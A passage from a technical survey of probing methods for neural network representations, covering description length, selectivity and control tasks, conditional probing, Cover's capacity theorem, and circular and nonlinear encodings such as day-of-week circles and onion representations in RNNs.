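Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe designs, which had one or two hidden layers and between 50 and 1,000 units per layer. At layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags with eight of the ten designs. The online code was shorter for the real tags with all ten designs, at 163 to 173 kilobits against 275 to 438 for the random tags. Because the codelength for random tags varied by more than half across designs, it makes sense to compare codelengths only between probes of the same design.

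The random seed also mattered less for codelength than for accuracy. With one seed, accuracy was 97.48% on layer 1 and 97.31% on layer 2, but another seed reversed the order, with 97.38% and 97.48%. The codelengths of the two layers were well separated with all five seeds.

In a test on a larger collection of text, Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random matrices. Part-of-speech accuracy on layer 1 fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the online code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. The online and variational codes mostly agreed across seven tasks, though not in every close case. When the task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code for layer 2 was slightly shorter with the random network (54.3 kilobits against 56.8), while the online code was clearly shorter with the trained one (55 against 65).

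The online code is the more practical of the two for someone planning a new head. It uses the ordinary training procedure, and its intermediate results show what loss to expect with 64, 128 or 256 labels. With stored vectors and a linear head, the repeated fitting takes very little compute. The result depends on the order of the labels, especially in small datasets, so it is best to average over several random orders.

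### Rankings can change with the number of labels

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, objected that codelength depends on the number of labels in the dataset, n. They plot a probe's loss on new data against the number of labels it was trained on. An ordinary probe score is the height of this curve at n, and the online codelength is roughly the area under it up to n. When the curves of two representations cross, the ranking under either measure can depend on n.

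Their theoretical example uses inputs of d random bits. The label is the parity of a fixed, secret subset of those bits, so it is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. One representation is the label itself, flipped with probability α, and the other is the raw input. If α is 0.1, the noisy label gives 90% accuracy at once and never improves. The raw input is useless at first, but d linearly independent examples let the probe solve a system of equations and predict every label correctly.

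For d = 100 the codelengths are easy to work out. With the noisy label, each label costs 0.47 bits for ever. With the raw input, each new independent example costs 1 bit and everything else is free, so the total stops at 100 bits. The noisy label therefore has the shorter code up to about 213 labels, although the raw input already gives better predictions soon after the first 100. (The probe has to be one that can solve such equations. A linear head would fail here for the same reason as in the exclusive-or example.)

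Whitney and colleagues also found such reversals in real data. Among ELMo's layers, layer 0 had the shortest code for part-of-speech tagging with 461 labels and the longest with 474,838. On MNIST, they compared raw pixels, the features of a network trained on other images, and the features of an autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct images. The autoencoder's features gave the lowest loss of the three with 60 labels and the highest with 31,936.

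They proposed choosing a target loss ε first and then measuring what it costs to reach it. If L(n) is the expected loss on new data of a probe trained on n labels, their two measures are:

surplus description length = Σ_{n=1}^{∞} max(0, L(n) − ε)

ε-sample complexity = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε

*Surplus description length* is the area between the loss curve and the target, and *ε-sample complexity* is the number of labels at which the curve reaches the target. If the loss never rises as labels are added, neither value changes once the dataset is large enough to reach the target. A smaller dataset gives only lower bounds. With 60 MNIST labels and a target of 0.1 nats (0.14 bits), none of the three representations reached the target, so the ε-sample complexity of each was known only to be more than 60. With the larger set, the features learned from other images needed 3,395 labels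 and the pixels needed 31,936, while the autoencoder's features still did not reach the target.

The target has to be attainable. If the target loss is below H(Y|X), both measures are infinite for any representation. With a fixed family of heads, they are also infinite if it is below H_V(Y|Z). Whitney and colleagues suggest setting the target to the loss of a large model trained on the raw input, or to the performance the finished system needs. Sample complexity also works with accuracy as the target.

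They concede that an ordinary validation score may be the right measure if only a fixed set of data will ever be available. This exception covers many repairs. Someone with 200 labelled mistakes and no budget for more wants the best head that can be trained on those 200, and it doesn't matter which representation would perform best with 20,000.

### Can it be read, and can it be read from 200 labels?

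V-information shows whether a head in this family can read the answer from the representation. Description length, together with the learning curve it is computed from, shows whether 200 labels are enough for a head to learn to do so. The table compares A and B on the measures so far, assuming that 0.05 bits is the lowest loss any head in the family can reach.

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| V-information | 0.95 bits | 0.95 bits |
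| Loss after training on 128 labels | 0.25 bits | 0.8 bits |
| Loss after training on 256 labels | 0.1 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Online codelength of 1,024 labels | 179.2 bits | 380.8 bits |
| Surplus description length, ε = 0.25 bits | 64 bits | 227.2 bits |
| Smallest tested number of labels that reaches 0.25 bits | 128 | 512 |

With 200 labels, a head on A would have a loss between 0.1 and 0.25 bits, and a head on B would have a loss between 0.5 and 0.8 bits. The head on B needs about 300 more labels. In the three-part split of the loss, its whole shortfall against the best head is readout gap, but it could easily be mistaken for a large encoding gap that requires retraining the network.

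The shape of the curve helps to tell these cases apart. If the loss is still falling when the labels run out, more labels will probably help. If it has levelled off far above the target, an encoding gap or lost information is more likely. For example, the loss of a linear head on the exclusive-or problem stays at 1 bit or above however many labels there are. But a flat curve isn't proof, because in the parity example the loss stays close to 1 bit for nearly 100 labels and then drops to zero.

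Surplus description length needs a target, and the lowest possible loss is usually unknown. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, avoid this problem by subtracting the final model's loss on new data:

excess description length = L_online − n·(test loss of the final model)

If the labels are random, this measure averages zero, because nothing learned from the training labels helps predict new ones. Donoway and colleagues use it to distinguish fine-tuning that *elicits* an ability the model already has from fine-tuning that *teaches* a new one. They report that small adapters began to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter when eliciting, but only above about 1 bit per parameter when teaching. Training a model on multiplication first moved a later task towards the eliciting pattern and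 cut the information that task required by a factor of 10 to 100.

By analogy, if the representation already held the answer in a convenient form, we would expect the new head to reduce the loss a lot after training on little data. Needing little data doesn't mean much on its own, because that also happens when there is nothing to learn.

Donoway and colleagues also discuss how a single label can identify the correct rule among many. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely rules and only one of them predicts YES for a certain question. If the answer is YES, that label eliminates all the other rules and provides 10 bits of information. It also takes 10 bits to encode. The researchers also claim that a label's mutual information with the rule can reach log m for m rules even when the label has little entropy. That can't be right, because mutual information never exceeds the entropy of either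 variable. A yes/no label provides at most 1 bit on average, so finding one rule among 1,024 takes at least 10 labels on average. If the only open question is whether the model's YES and NO are swapped, one reliable label is enough.

### Epiplexity

A more recent measure concerns the data a model learns from. Finzi and colleagues, whose pseudorandom generator appeared in the previous section, define *epiplexity* as the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing time can extract from data. For a dataset X, they consider all programs P that can assign probabilities to X within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

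|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits. The length of the best program, S_T(X), is the epiplexity. The remaining term, H_T(X), is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that still looks random to this observer. The output of a good pseudorandom generator has almost no epiplexity and nearly maximal time-bounded entropy. A constantly repeating pattern has little of either.

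One way to estimate epiplexity is to train a network and take the area between its loss curve and its final loss. The learning cost in the online code is calculated the same way. Finzi and colleagues call this estimate heuristic and also offer a more rigorous one that takes 2 to 10 times as long. They want epiplexity to be high because a model that has absorbed more structure may be able to reuse it elsewhere, whereas for a new head a low learning cost is better.

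Epiplexity doesn't measure whether the structure is relevant to a particular label, as Finzi and colleagues state. In one of their experiments, they trained models on chess games with the final position written either before or after the moves. Putting the position first gave higher epiplexity. After further training, the models trained with the position first were clearly better than the others at judging which side was ahead, but about as good at finding the best move.

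In *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, Li (2026) built two artificial datasets to separate how much structure a model learns from how useful that structure is for the task. Dataset A had rich patterns that were irrelevant to the label, and a useful cue in only 10% of its sequences. Dataset B had simpler patterns and the cue in 95%. Li trained small language models on each, froze them and fitted nonlinear probes. A general score for learned structure was higher for A with all three random seeds, but on test data with altered background patterns, the probes were more accurate for B with two of the three. However, Li's score was essentially the model's lowest validation loss with the sign reversed, whereas epiplexity is designed to exclude the remaining loss. The experiment is therefore better evidence against using low loss as a stand-in for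 learned structure than against epiplexity.

The conditional version of epiplexity, S_T(Y|Z), does depend on a label Y. It is the length of the best program for predicting Y from Z, so it measures how complicated the best head is, not how well that head predicts. If the label is the sign of one entry of Z, a very short program predicts it perfectly. If the label is unrelated to Z, the best program is also very short, because it can only give the frequency of each answer. The epiplexity is close to zero in both cases, and only the remaining loss, H_T(Y|Z), distinguishes them.

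## When does a good probe score credit the representation and not the probe?

A new head can score well either because the network already computes the answer and the head only reads it off, or because the head learned the task from its training labels, using a representation that holds little more than a copy of the input. The score alone doesn't distinguish these cases, and even a linear head can learn more than its simplicity suggests.

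### How many labellings can a linear head fit?

Take N representations of d numbers each, and label each one YES or NO by tossing a coin. There are 2^N possible labellings. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many of them a linear rule without a bias term can reproduce without a single error:

C(N, d) = 2 · Σ_{k=0}^{d−1} (N−1 choose k)

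The formula holds for points in *general position*, meaning that any d of them (or all of them, if there are fewer than d) are linearly independent. Points drawn at random from a continuous distribution almost always meet this condition. Real activations may not, because they often lie close to a lower-dimensional surface.

Orhan (2014) sets out the proof in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, adding one point at a time. If a boundary can separate the old points according to their labels while passing through the new point, shifting it slightly puts the new point on either side, so that labelling yields two new ones. Every other separable labelling yields one. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so C(N, d−1) of the old labellings yield two. This gives C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1), and applying it repeatedly gives the formula.

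A bias term counts as one more dimension, so d is 3 for the four points of the exclusive-or example. A linear head can therefore produce 2·(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The other two are exclusive-or and its opposite.

When N is no larger than d, the count is 2^N, which covers every possible labelling. A linear head on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the size in Llama 3.1 8B, can therefore fit any labelling of 1,000 examples in general position, even one chosen by coin tosses. At twice the dimension, 8,192 examples, it can fit exactly half of all labellings. The share falls from 98% at 8,000 examples to about 1% at 8,400. Cover called 2d the separating capacity of a linear unit, which is two examples per adjustable weight. A head with 1,025 values has a capacity of 2,050 examples, well above the 1,200 logic questions used with Qwen3-0.6B, so a perfect score on the questions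 used for fitting would be no evidence that the representation encodes the answers.

Cover also asked when the training labels determine a new point's label. A new point is ambiguous if two boundaries both fit all the training labels but put it on opposite sides. For random labels that happen to be separable, and for large d, Cover's formulas imply that nearly every new point is ambiguous until N passes 2d. After that, the ambiguous share is about d/(N − d), which is still one half at 12,288 examples for a state of 4,096 numbers. In practice, real examples of a category tend to cluster, and training methods tend to place the boundary midway between the categories. Cover's analysis leaves out both of these effects, which can let linear probes generalise from far fewer examples, though only a test on new examples can show that they have.

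### Control tasks and selectivity

Testing on new examples exposes a probe that has memorised a random label for each training example, but not one that has memorised something that recurs in the test set. For example, "the" is a determiner in every sentence, so a probe can do well on new sentences by identifying the word from its vector and looking up its usual tag, even if the network has added no information beyond the word's identity.

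Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can do this. Their *control task* for part-of-speech tagging, which Voita and Titov later reused, assigns one fixed random tag to each distinct word, or word type. They drew the tags in proportion to their real frequencies, so the real and control tasks have the same 45 possible outputs in similar proportions. Grammar doesn't help predict the random tags, so the best possible score is the share of test words that also occurred in the training data, plus whatever guessing achieves on the rest.

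Their second task was to find the word on which each word in a sentence depends grammatically. The output is a position, and sentences differ in length, so a fixed random answer would not work. Instead, each word type received one of three rules at random: point to itself, to the first word or to the last word.

*Selectivity* is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table gives the results for the first contextual layer of ELMo, with 39,832 training sentences and 1,000 units in each hidden layer.

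| Probe | Part of speech, real / random | Selectivity | Dependency, real / random | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (bilinear for dependency) | 97.2% / 71.2% | 26.0 | 89.0% / 82.4% | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% / 92.8% | 4.5 | 92.3% / 93.0% | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3% / 93.2% | 4.2 | 93.9% / 92.0% | 1.9 |

(A bilinear probe scores a pair of words by multiplying their two vectors through a matrix. Hewitt and Liang's running text credits it with a selectivity of 16.7, but in their table that figure belongs to the version trained with dropout.)

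Adding a hidden layer to the probe raised accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones. The small gain in tagging is therefore poor evidence that ELMo encodes part of speech nonlinearly, because the larger probe was also much better at memorising. The linear probe memorised too, getting 71% of the random tags right. For dependencies, hidden layers raised accuracy on the real task by 3 to 5 points, and Hewitt and Liang think that a bilinear probe may be unable to extract some information about sentence structure.

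Smaller probes were more selective and almost as accurate. When its hidden layer was cut from 1,000 units to 45 or fewer, the one-layer probe still tagged 97.2% of words correctly, while its accuracy on random tags fell to 80.6%. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain a probe, mostly did not help, and it lowered the selectivity of the two-layer tagging probe from 4.2 to 3.4. Voita and Titov propose codelength as an alternative that does not require such tuning.

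Probes with a hidden layer also made different errors from linear probes. They often mislabelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, which linear probes did much less. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe found separate signs of a plural and of a proper noun and combined them. If so, the probe was doing part of the tagging.

Selectivity also revealed a difference between layers that tagging accuracy barely showed. A linear probe reached 96.6% tagging accuracy on ELMo's second contextual layer and 96.3% on a network with untrained contextual layers. On random tags, the same probe reached only 65% on ELMo's second layer, compared with about 76% on the untrained network. Word identity was harder to read from ELMo's layer, so the probe there probably relied more on something the network had computed from context.

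### Should a probe be as good as possible?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the whole idea of holding a probe back. If the purpose of probing is to estimate the mutual information between a representation Z and a label Y, then any probe q with log loss L(q) gives a lower bound:

I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) − L(q)

The bound falls short of the true value by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true label distribution and the probe's predictions. A better probe, whatever its size, reduces this divergence and tightens the bound. On this view, a probe can learn the task only from information that the representation contains, so "the representation encodes the structure" and "the probe learned the task" are not competing explanations.

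Pimentel and colleagues still wanted a baseline, so they proposed *control functions*, which degrade the representation and leave the labels alone. A typical one replaces each contextual vector with a fixed vector for the word type. The *gain* is the information this removes, I(Z;Y) − I(c(Z);Y), where c is the control function. They tested BERT on eleven languages. For part of speech, BERT's vectors gave a higher information estimate than the control in only five. For labelling grammatical dependencies, they gave a higher estimate in every language analysed, but by at most 12%. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that part of speech depends mostly on the word itself and is a weak test of what context adds. The 96.3% from ELMo's untrained counterpart is consistent with this conclusion.

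Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge an awkward consequence of their argument. One-to-one mappings leave mutual information unchanged, so if BERT gives every sentence its own vectors, mutual information doesn't measure what BERT contributes. They therefore ask for a formal account of how easy information is to extract. *Conditional probing*, whose authors include both Hewitt and Liang, responds that V-information is such an account and that estimating mutual information was never the goal. Choosing a family V means hypothesizing how the network encodes a property.

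Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried to reconcile the two sides. They wrote the probe's loss as

L(q) = H(Y) − I(Z;Y) + KL(p‖q)

where p is the true distribution of the label given the representation. Since H(Y) is fixed, a low loss can come from an informative representation or from a probe that has learned the task closely, which they take as proof that Hewitt and Liang's distinction is valid. The identity is correct, but it supports the distinction less than it seems to. The divergence can't be negative, so apart from sampling noise a probe can only understate the information in a representation. If a balanced yes/no label has a held-out loss of 0.1 bits, the representation carries at least 0.9 bits about it, however large the probe. The identity does expose a risk in comparing two representations, because one may have the lower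 loss only because its probe came closer to the optimum.

Zhu and Rudzicz also derived that selectivity, measured in log loss, has the same error as gain, up to irrelevant terms. Their derivation assumes that the random labels are independent of the representations. This assumption fails in Hewitt and Liang's control task because each tag is a fixed function of the word, so any vector that identifies the word also determines its tag. No probe could have learned 71% of the tags if they were independent of the representations. The equivalence holds for a different control, in which a new random label is drawn for every example.

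Their experiment is weaker support than they suggest. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between selectivity and gain was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They call this high agreement because accuracy and log-loss scores for a single control correlated no better (0.06 to 0.18). But with correlations this low, a probe that ranks near the top on one criterion can rank almost anywhere on the other. The choice between accuracy and log loss seems to matter at least as much as the choice of control.

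### A method that looked selective and failed the control task

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) put 200 trainable virtual tokens in front of the text and had a frozen GPT-2 give the tag as its next token, with no probe added on top. For comparison, they also fitted ordinary probes, and they repeated everything on a GPT-2 with random weights.

| Method | Real tags, trained / untrained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained / untrained GPT-2 |
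|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% / 13.1% | 74.5% / 7.7% |
| Two-layer probe | 94.0% / 47.9% | 69.6% / 45.7% |
| Linear probe | 89.6% / 38.8% | 48.8% / 35.8% |

On the untrained network, prompting was barely more accurate than always guessing the most common tag (12.6%), so it seemed to learn almost nothing by itself. With the trained network, however, it scored 74.48% on the control task, which made it the least selective of the three. Li and colleagues concluded that accuracy on a control task depends on the representation as well as on the probe.

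That contradicts Hewitt and Liang's statement that only the probe can learn such a task, though both claims are partly right. The table that links words to random tags can't come from GPT-2, because the tags were drawn after GPT-2 was trained. But the information about which word is present does come from the representation, and Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers depends on this. It is therefore safest to change only the probe or only the representation when comparing selectivity.

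Prompting also changes more than the readout, because the added tokens affect the computation in later layers. Its 94.3% score therefore doesn't show what a new head could do with GPT-2's ordinary representations.

The two sides answer different questions about whether a new head will be enough. Pimentel and colleagues' advice to use the best available probe suits an estimate of the conditional entropy H(Y|Z), which limits how well any head can do. But to estimate what a small family of heads can recover, we have to use only probes from that family.

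### Measuring from a baseline

The simplest baseline comparison subtracts the baseline's probe score from the representation's. *Conditional probing* shows how this can mislead. A representation that encoded part of speech only for ambiguous words, for example, would do worse than a plain word vector, because most words aren't ambiguous, and the subtraction would suggest that the representation adds nothing.

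The remedy is to give the baseline B to both probes. One probe sees B together with the representation Z, and the other sees B together with a vector of zeros. The difference in log loss estimates the conditional V-information:

I_V(Z→Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B, Z)

Suppose the best head has a loss of 0.4 bits on the baseline, 1.2 bits on the representation and 0.1 bits on both together. Subtracting the representation's loss from the baseline's gives −0.8 bits. Conditional probing subtracts the joint loss instead and gives 0.3 bits, the amount that the representation adds to the baseline. On ELMo, with the non-contextual word vector as the baseline, simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits about coarse part-of-speech tags for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent decline between the layers came from losing word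 information that the baseline already supplied. Conditioning hardly changed the pattern for named entities and sentiment. In a repair, the natural baseline is the model's own margin, since the new head has to add something to it.

*How High Is 0.6?* adds an upper reference point. The *floor* is the R² that a declared set of simple inputs can reach, the *ceiling* is the R² that the full input can reach, and the *headroom* is the difference. A probe's normalised score is the share of the headroom that it recovers:

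U = (R² of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Comparing a probe's score with a floor and a ceiling is useful when the data change. In one experiment, small transformers had to combine the results of several studies of the same effect, which requires inferring how much the true effects vary between studies. After a shift in the data, the R² of a probe for the studies' total precision fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe recovered 78% of the distance from floor to ceiling before the shift and 82% after it. The gain from conditional probing roughly halved, and without a ceiling this would have led to the wrong conclusion that the representation had got worse.

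Floors can also be high enough to explain a published result. The same work recomputed the floors for four well-known probing studies, using only the input text or, for the board game Othello, only a record of who placed each disc. The ceiling is exactly 1 for Othello, because the moves determine the board, and is set to 1 for the other studies. Results for places are scored by R² and the rest by accuracy.

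| What the probe predicts | Floor | Published probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places in New York City, Llama-2 7B / 70B | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | about −16% / 4% |
| Othello squares as black, white or empty (linear) | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Othello squares as mine, theirs or empty (linear) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 | 94% |
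| Age, gender, education and status of a chatbot's user | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 | within the margin of error |

In Othello, a move can flip discs that the opponent placed earlier, and the floor doesn't simulate this. A linear probe trained on black-and-white labels scores below the floor, but one recovers nearly everything when the labels mark which discs belong to the player about to move. The representation therefore already contained the board, but the linear probe missed it with black-and-white labels. The comparison with the floor isn't entirely even, because the floors use nonlinear models while this probe is linear. A nonlinear probe recovered 45% of the headroom on the black-and-white labels.

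The user-attribute conversations were role-played to reveal the attribute, so a high score on them cannot show whether the model represents it. Such text cues also matter for probes in deployment. A floor also depends on which simple inputs someone chooses, and *How High Is 0.6?* recommends declaring them before looking at probe scores.

### Controls in current use

Each control removes a different explanation for a high score.

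| Control | What it keeps | What a high score on it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Input, architecture and probe | The probe can solve the task from a scrambled copy of the input |
| Input text alone | Labels and test split | The wording gives the answer away |
| One random vector per word | Word identity | Knowing the word is enough |
| One random label per word or position | Representations and probe | The probe can recognise the word or position and memorise its label |
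| Labels shuffled within a position | Representations, probe and the success rate at each position | Position alone predicts the label |

A probe can score well above chance even on an untrained network. In *Reasoning as State Transition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen2.5-7B for the answers to reasoning problems before the model had written anything, using a method that also adjusts the input embeddings slightly. On most tasks, a randomly initialised copy did little better than majority guessing. But on two levels of a multiple-choice deduction task, it reached 55% and 57%, where guessing gives 25%. The trained model reached 100% on both, so training accounts for only about 45 of the 75 points by which it beat guessing.

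Shuffling within positions suits text that a model generates step by step. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took hidden states from a model's written reasoning and inserted them, one at a time, into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They labelled a state "recovering" if the model then answered correctly. Over 25 tasks, a linear probe predicted this label with a mean AUC of 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

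Earlier states recover the answer more often than later ones, so the probe might have detected only how far along the reasoning was. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position and refitted the probe. Its AUC was 0.55 for Llama and 0.53 for Qwen, so position explains little of the result. With one random label for each position, the AUC was 0.62 and 0.60, so the probe could partly detect a state's position. The averages don't show that Qwen's original probe failed on a causal judgement task, with an AUC of only 0.52.

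All these probes still train on correct answers. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, removed that source of information by training language models with random rewards. They took two checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, and trained both on the same stored answers to arithmetic problems with the same random rewards. With answers written by the later checkpoint, the earlier one improved by 2.9 percentage points on average and the later one by 13.7. Random rewards can't teach arithmetic, so the difference must come from what each checkpoint already had. One of their best runs rose from 13.5% to 80%, but picking the best of 16 runs requires knowing the correct answers. The method also changes the network, so it can't show that a frozen representation is good enough for a new head.

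### What a correction has to prove

If the aim is a working decision, a head that learned the task itself is acceptable as long as it passes a test on held-out cases that are new in the same ways as the cases it will be used on. A tagger that has memorised words will pass a test on new sentences but fail on new words. For similar reasons, Mehrafarin and Konstas never let states from one question appear in both the training and the test data. The text-only floor is still worth computing, because if a small classifier on the input text does as well as the new head, there is no need to run the language model.

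Held-out accuracy alone doesn't show that the model already represented the answer. The head must also be too limited to have learned the task, or controls must rule out the other explanations. The new threshold for Qwen3-0.6B could have learned almost no logic, because on 1,200 questions with different margins, a threshold can produce only 1,201 of the 2^1,200 possible labellings. Setting it to the median margin, which requires no labels, worked equally well. The 81% accuracy must therefore come from the margin that the model computed. It is less certain that the margin reflects deduction, because it could follow a surface cue, such as how many words the conclusion shares with the premises. An accuracy floor computed from the text of the questions would help to settle that.

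## What if the information is present in a form a linear head cannot read?

A linear head can fail on new data even though the representation contains the answer, as in the exclusive-or example. How often this happens in trained networks has to be measured, but much work on language models assumes that it is rare. This assumption is called the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that networks represent features, such as the sentiment of a review, as directions in activation space. The weak form covers some of the features a network uses, and the strong form covers all of them.

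*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* counted 149 new papers that used the phrase in 2024 and 447 in 2025. It lists findings that models represent many features linearly, including sentiment, truthfulness, political leaning and the location of places, as well as counterexamples to the strong form of the hypothesis, such as circles for days of the week and spirals for numbers in addition. No counterexample can refute the weak form, because it claims only that some features are linear.

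The survey therefore proposes stating the hypothesis for one model, one layer, one feature and one set of data at a time. The feature counts as linearly represented if some matrix W and vector b satisfy

E[loss(W·h + b, correct value)] ≤ ε

where ε is a tolerance fixed in advance. With log loss, this is essentially the condition H_V(Y|Z) ≤ ε for the family of linear heads, so for any particular label the hypothesis is a claim about usable information. Evidence from one layer doesn't carry over to another. According to the survey, experiments find the clearest linear structure in middle layers, although the theory that predicts such structure covers only the last layer, where the model's own head is.

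### Days and months on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B represent the days of the week around a circle in calendar order, and the months around another. They fitted a linear map from the activations to the point (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7), where k is the number of the day.

Engels and colleagues then tested whether the models use these circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143. The researchers moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole layer. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only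 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions correctly.

To see what a linear head can read from a circle, suppose that the representation consists only of the two circle coordinates. For a day at angle θ, a linear head computes

a·cos θ + b·sin θ + c = r·cos(θ − φ) + c

This score is positive on a single arc of the circle, so a yes/no head can read any label whose YES cases are next to each other on the circle, such as "January to June" (a half-circle) or "weekend" (a shorter arc). Of the 128 ways to label seven days YES or NO, 44 are readable, which matches Cover's formula for seven points and three adjustable values.

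| Label | Separate runs of YES around the circle | Best linear rule gets right | Polynomial degree needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday or Sunday | 1 | 7 of 7 days | 1 |
| January to June | 1 | 12 of 12 months | 1 |
| Monday, Wednesday or Friday | 3 | 5 of 7 days | 3 |
| Every second month | 6 | 7 of 12 months | 6 |

The last column follows because a polynomial of degree n in the two coordinates changes sign at most 2n times around the circle. If all months are equally common, a linear logistic head that tries to separate every second month from the rest does no better in log loss than a coin toss. The odd and even months both average to the centre of the circle, so the argument from the exclusive-or example applies.

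A linear head with one row per day can still identify every day. If the row for day j is (cos 2πj/7, sin 2πj/7), the correct day always gets the highest score. A lookup table can then convert that day into an answer to "Is it Monday, Wednesday or Friday?" The two steps together are a nonlinear readout, but the table needs no training because anyone who knows the rule can write it.

Whether the circle is a nonlinear representation therefore depends on the definition. Engels and colleagues call it linear because it lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and nonlinear because one dimension isn't enough. No rotation splits it into two statistically independent parts, because knowing the cosine narrows the sine to two values. The survey counts it as an exception, but under its own definition a circle is linearly represented if the feature is the pair of coordinates. The circle is still a counterexample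 to the idea that every concept has a single direction.

Real activations also have thousands of dimensions. If the average activations for the seven days are in general position, a linear head can give them any labels, including YES for every second day. But it would have to rely on small differences outside the plane of the circle, and finding those among the noise takes more labeled examples.

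Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) measured the noise within the plane in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They collected web excerpts ending in a weekday and ran them through Llama 3.1 8B. The points for a single day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days. Most of the scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days alike. When they put each day into the same excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven points, the scatter fell to 0.23. An ordinary head receives only one version of the excerpt, so it can correct for the shift only if it can detect the shift from other directions.

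The same experiments cast doubt on whether points between two days represent anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moves the activation towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the effect, but the shift was at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused similar shifts. Moving the activation up to halfway towards the next day changed the model's predicted time of day by less than 0.02 hours, whereas moving it equally far along a separate early–late direction changed the prediction by one to two hours. A head for the time of day should therefore read the early–late direction, which a linear head can do.

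### Token order stored by magnitude

Small recurrent networks provide a clearer exception. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained networks that read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single state vector. They had to repeat up to nine random tokens from a set of 30. A state of 48 or 64 numbers is too small to hold a separate direction for each of the 270 combinations of token and position. The smallest networks instead used the same direction for a token wherever it occurred, and encoded the token's position by the size of its contribution to the state.

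A one-dimensional example shows why this defeats a linear head. Suppose that three tokens t₁, t₂ and t₃ are each +1 or −1, and that the network stores

h = 4t₁ + 2t₂ + t₃

The eight possible sequences give eight different values of h, from −7 to 7, so no information is lost. The sign of h gives t₁. But t₂ is +1 when h is 7, 5, −1 or −3, and −1 when h is 3, 1, −5 or −7, so no threshold on h separates the two cases. The best threshold gets six of the eight right for t₂, and only five for t₃. Decoding the tokens in order recovers all three exactly, because once t₁ is known, the sign of h − 4t₁ gives t₂, and h − 4t₁ − 2t₂ equals t₃.

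The small networks decode their states in the same way, one token at a time. The first token makes the largest contribution to the state, so the output layer picks it. The network then receives that token as its next input and subtracts the token's contribution, so the second token's becomes the largest. Csordás and colleagues call these layered states "onion representations". In networks whose states have 64 numbers, a linear probe and an MLP probe that had to name all the tokens at once both failed. So did a recurrent probe that didn't receive its own earlier answers. A probe designed to remove one token's contribution at a time was 98% accurate.

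A nonlinear head is therefore not always enough, because it may also have to follow the right decoding procedure. The form of the representation depended on how the network decoded it during training. Networks of the same size that didn't receive their own outputs as input learned states that one-shot probes could read.

Larger networks had less need for onion representations. Csordás and colleagues looked for a separate linear subspace for each position and tested these subspaces by swapping their contents between two sequences. The swap produced the intended output in 91% of cases for networks with 512 numbers in their state and in all cases for those with 1,024, but in none for those with 48 or 64. The researchers suspect that transformers could also learn onion representations, because transformers have to fit many features into relatively few dimensions, but they didn't test any transformers.

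### Othello, or how to pose the label

The Othello scores in the previous section come from the best-known dispute over nonlinear encoding. A linear probe did badly when the discs were labelled black and white, but well when they were labelled "mine" and "theirs". In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares, and each move flips the opposing discs it encloses. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal games. The model received only lists of moves, not boards, yet its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

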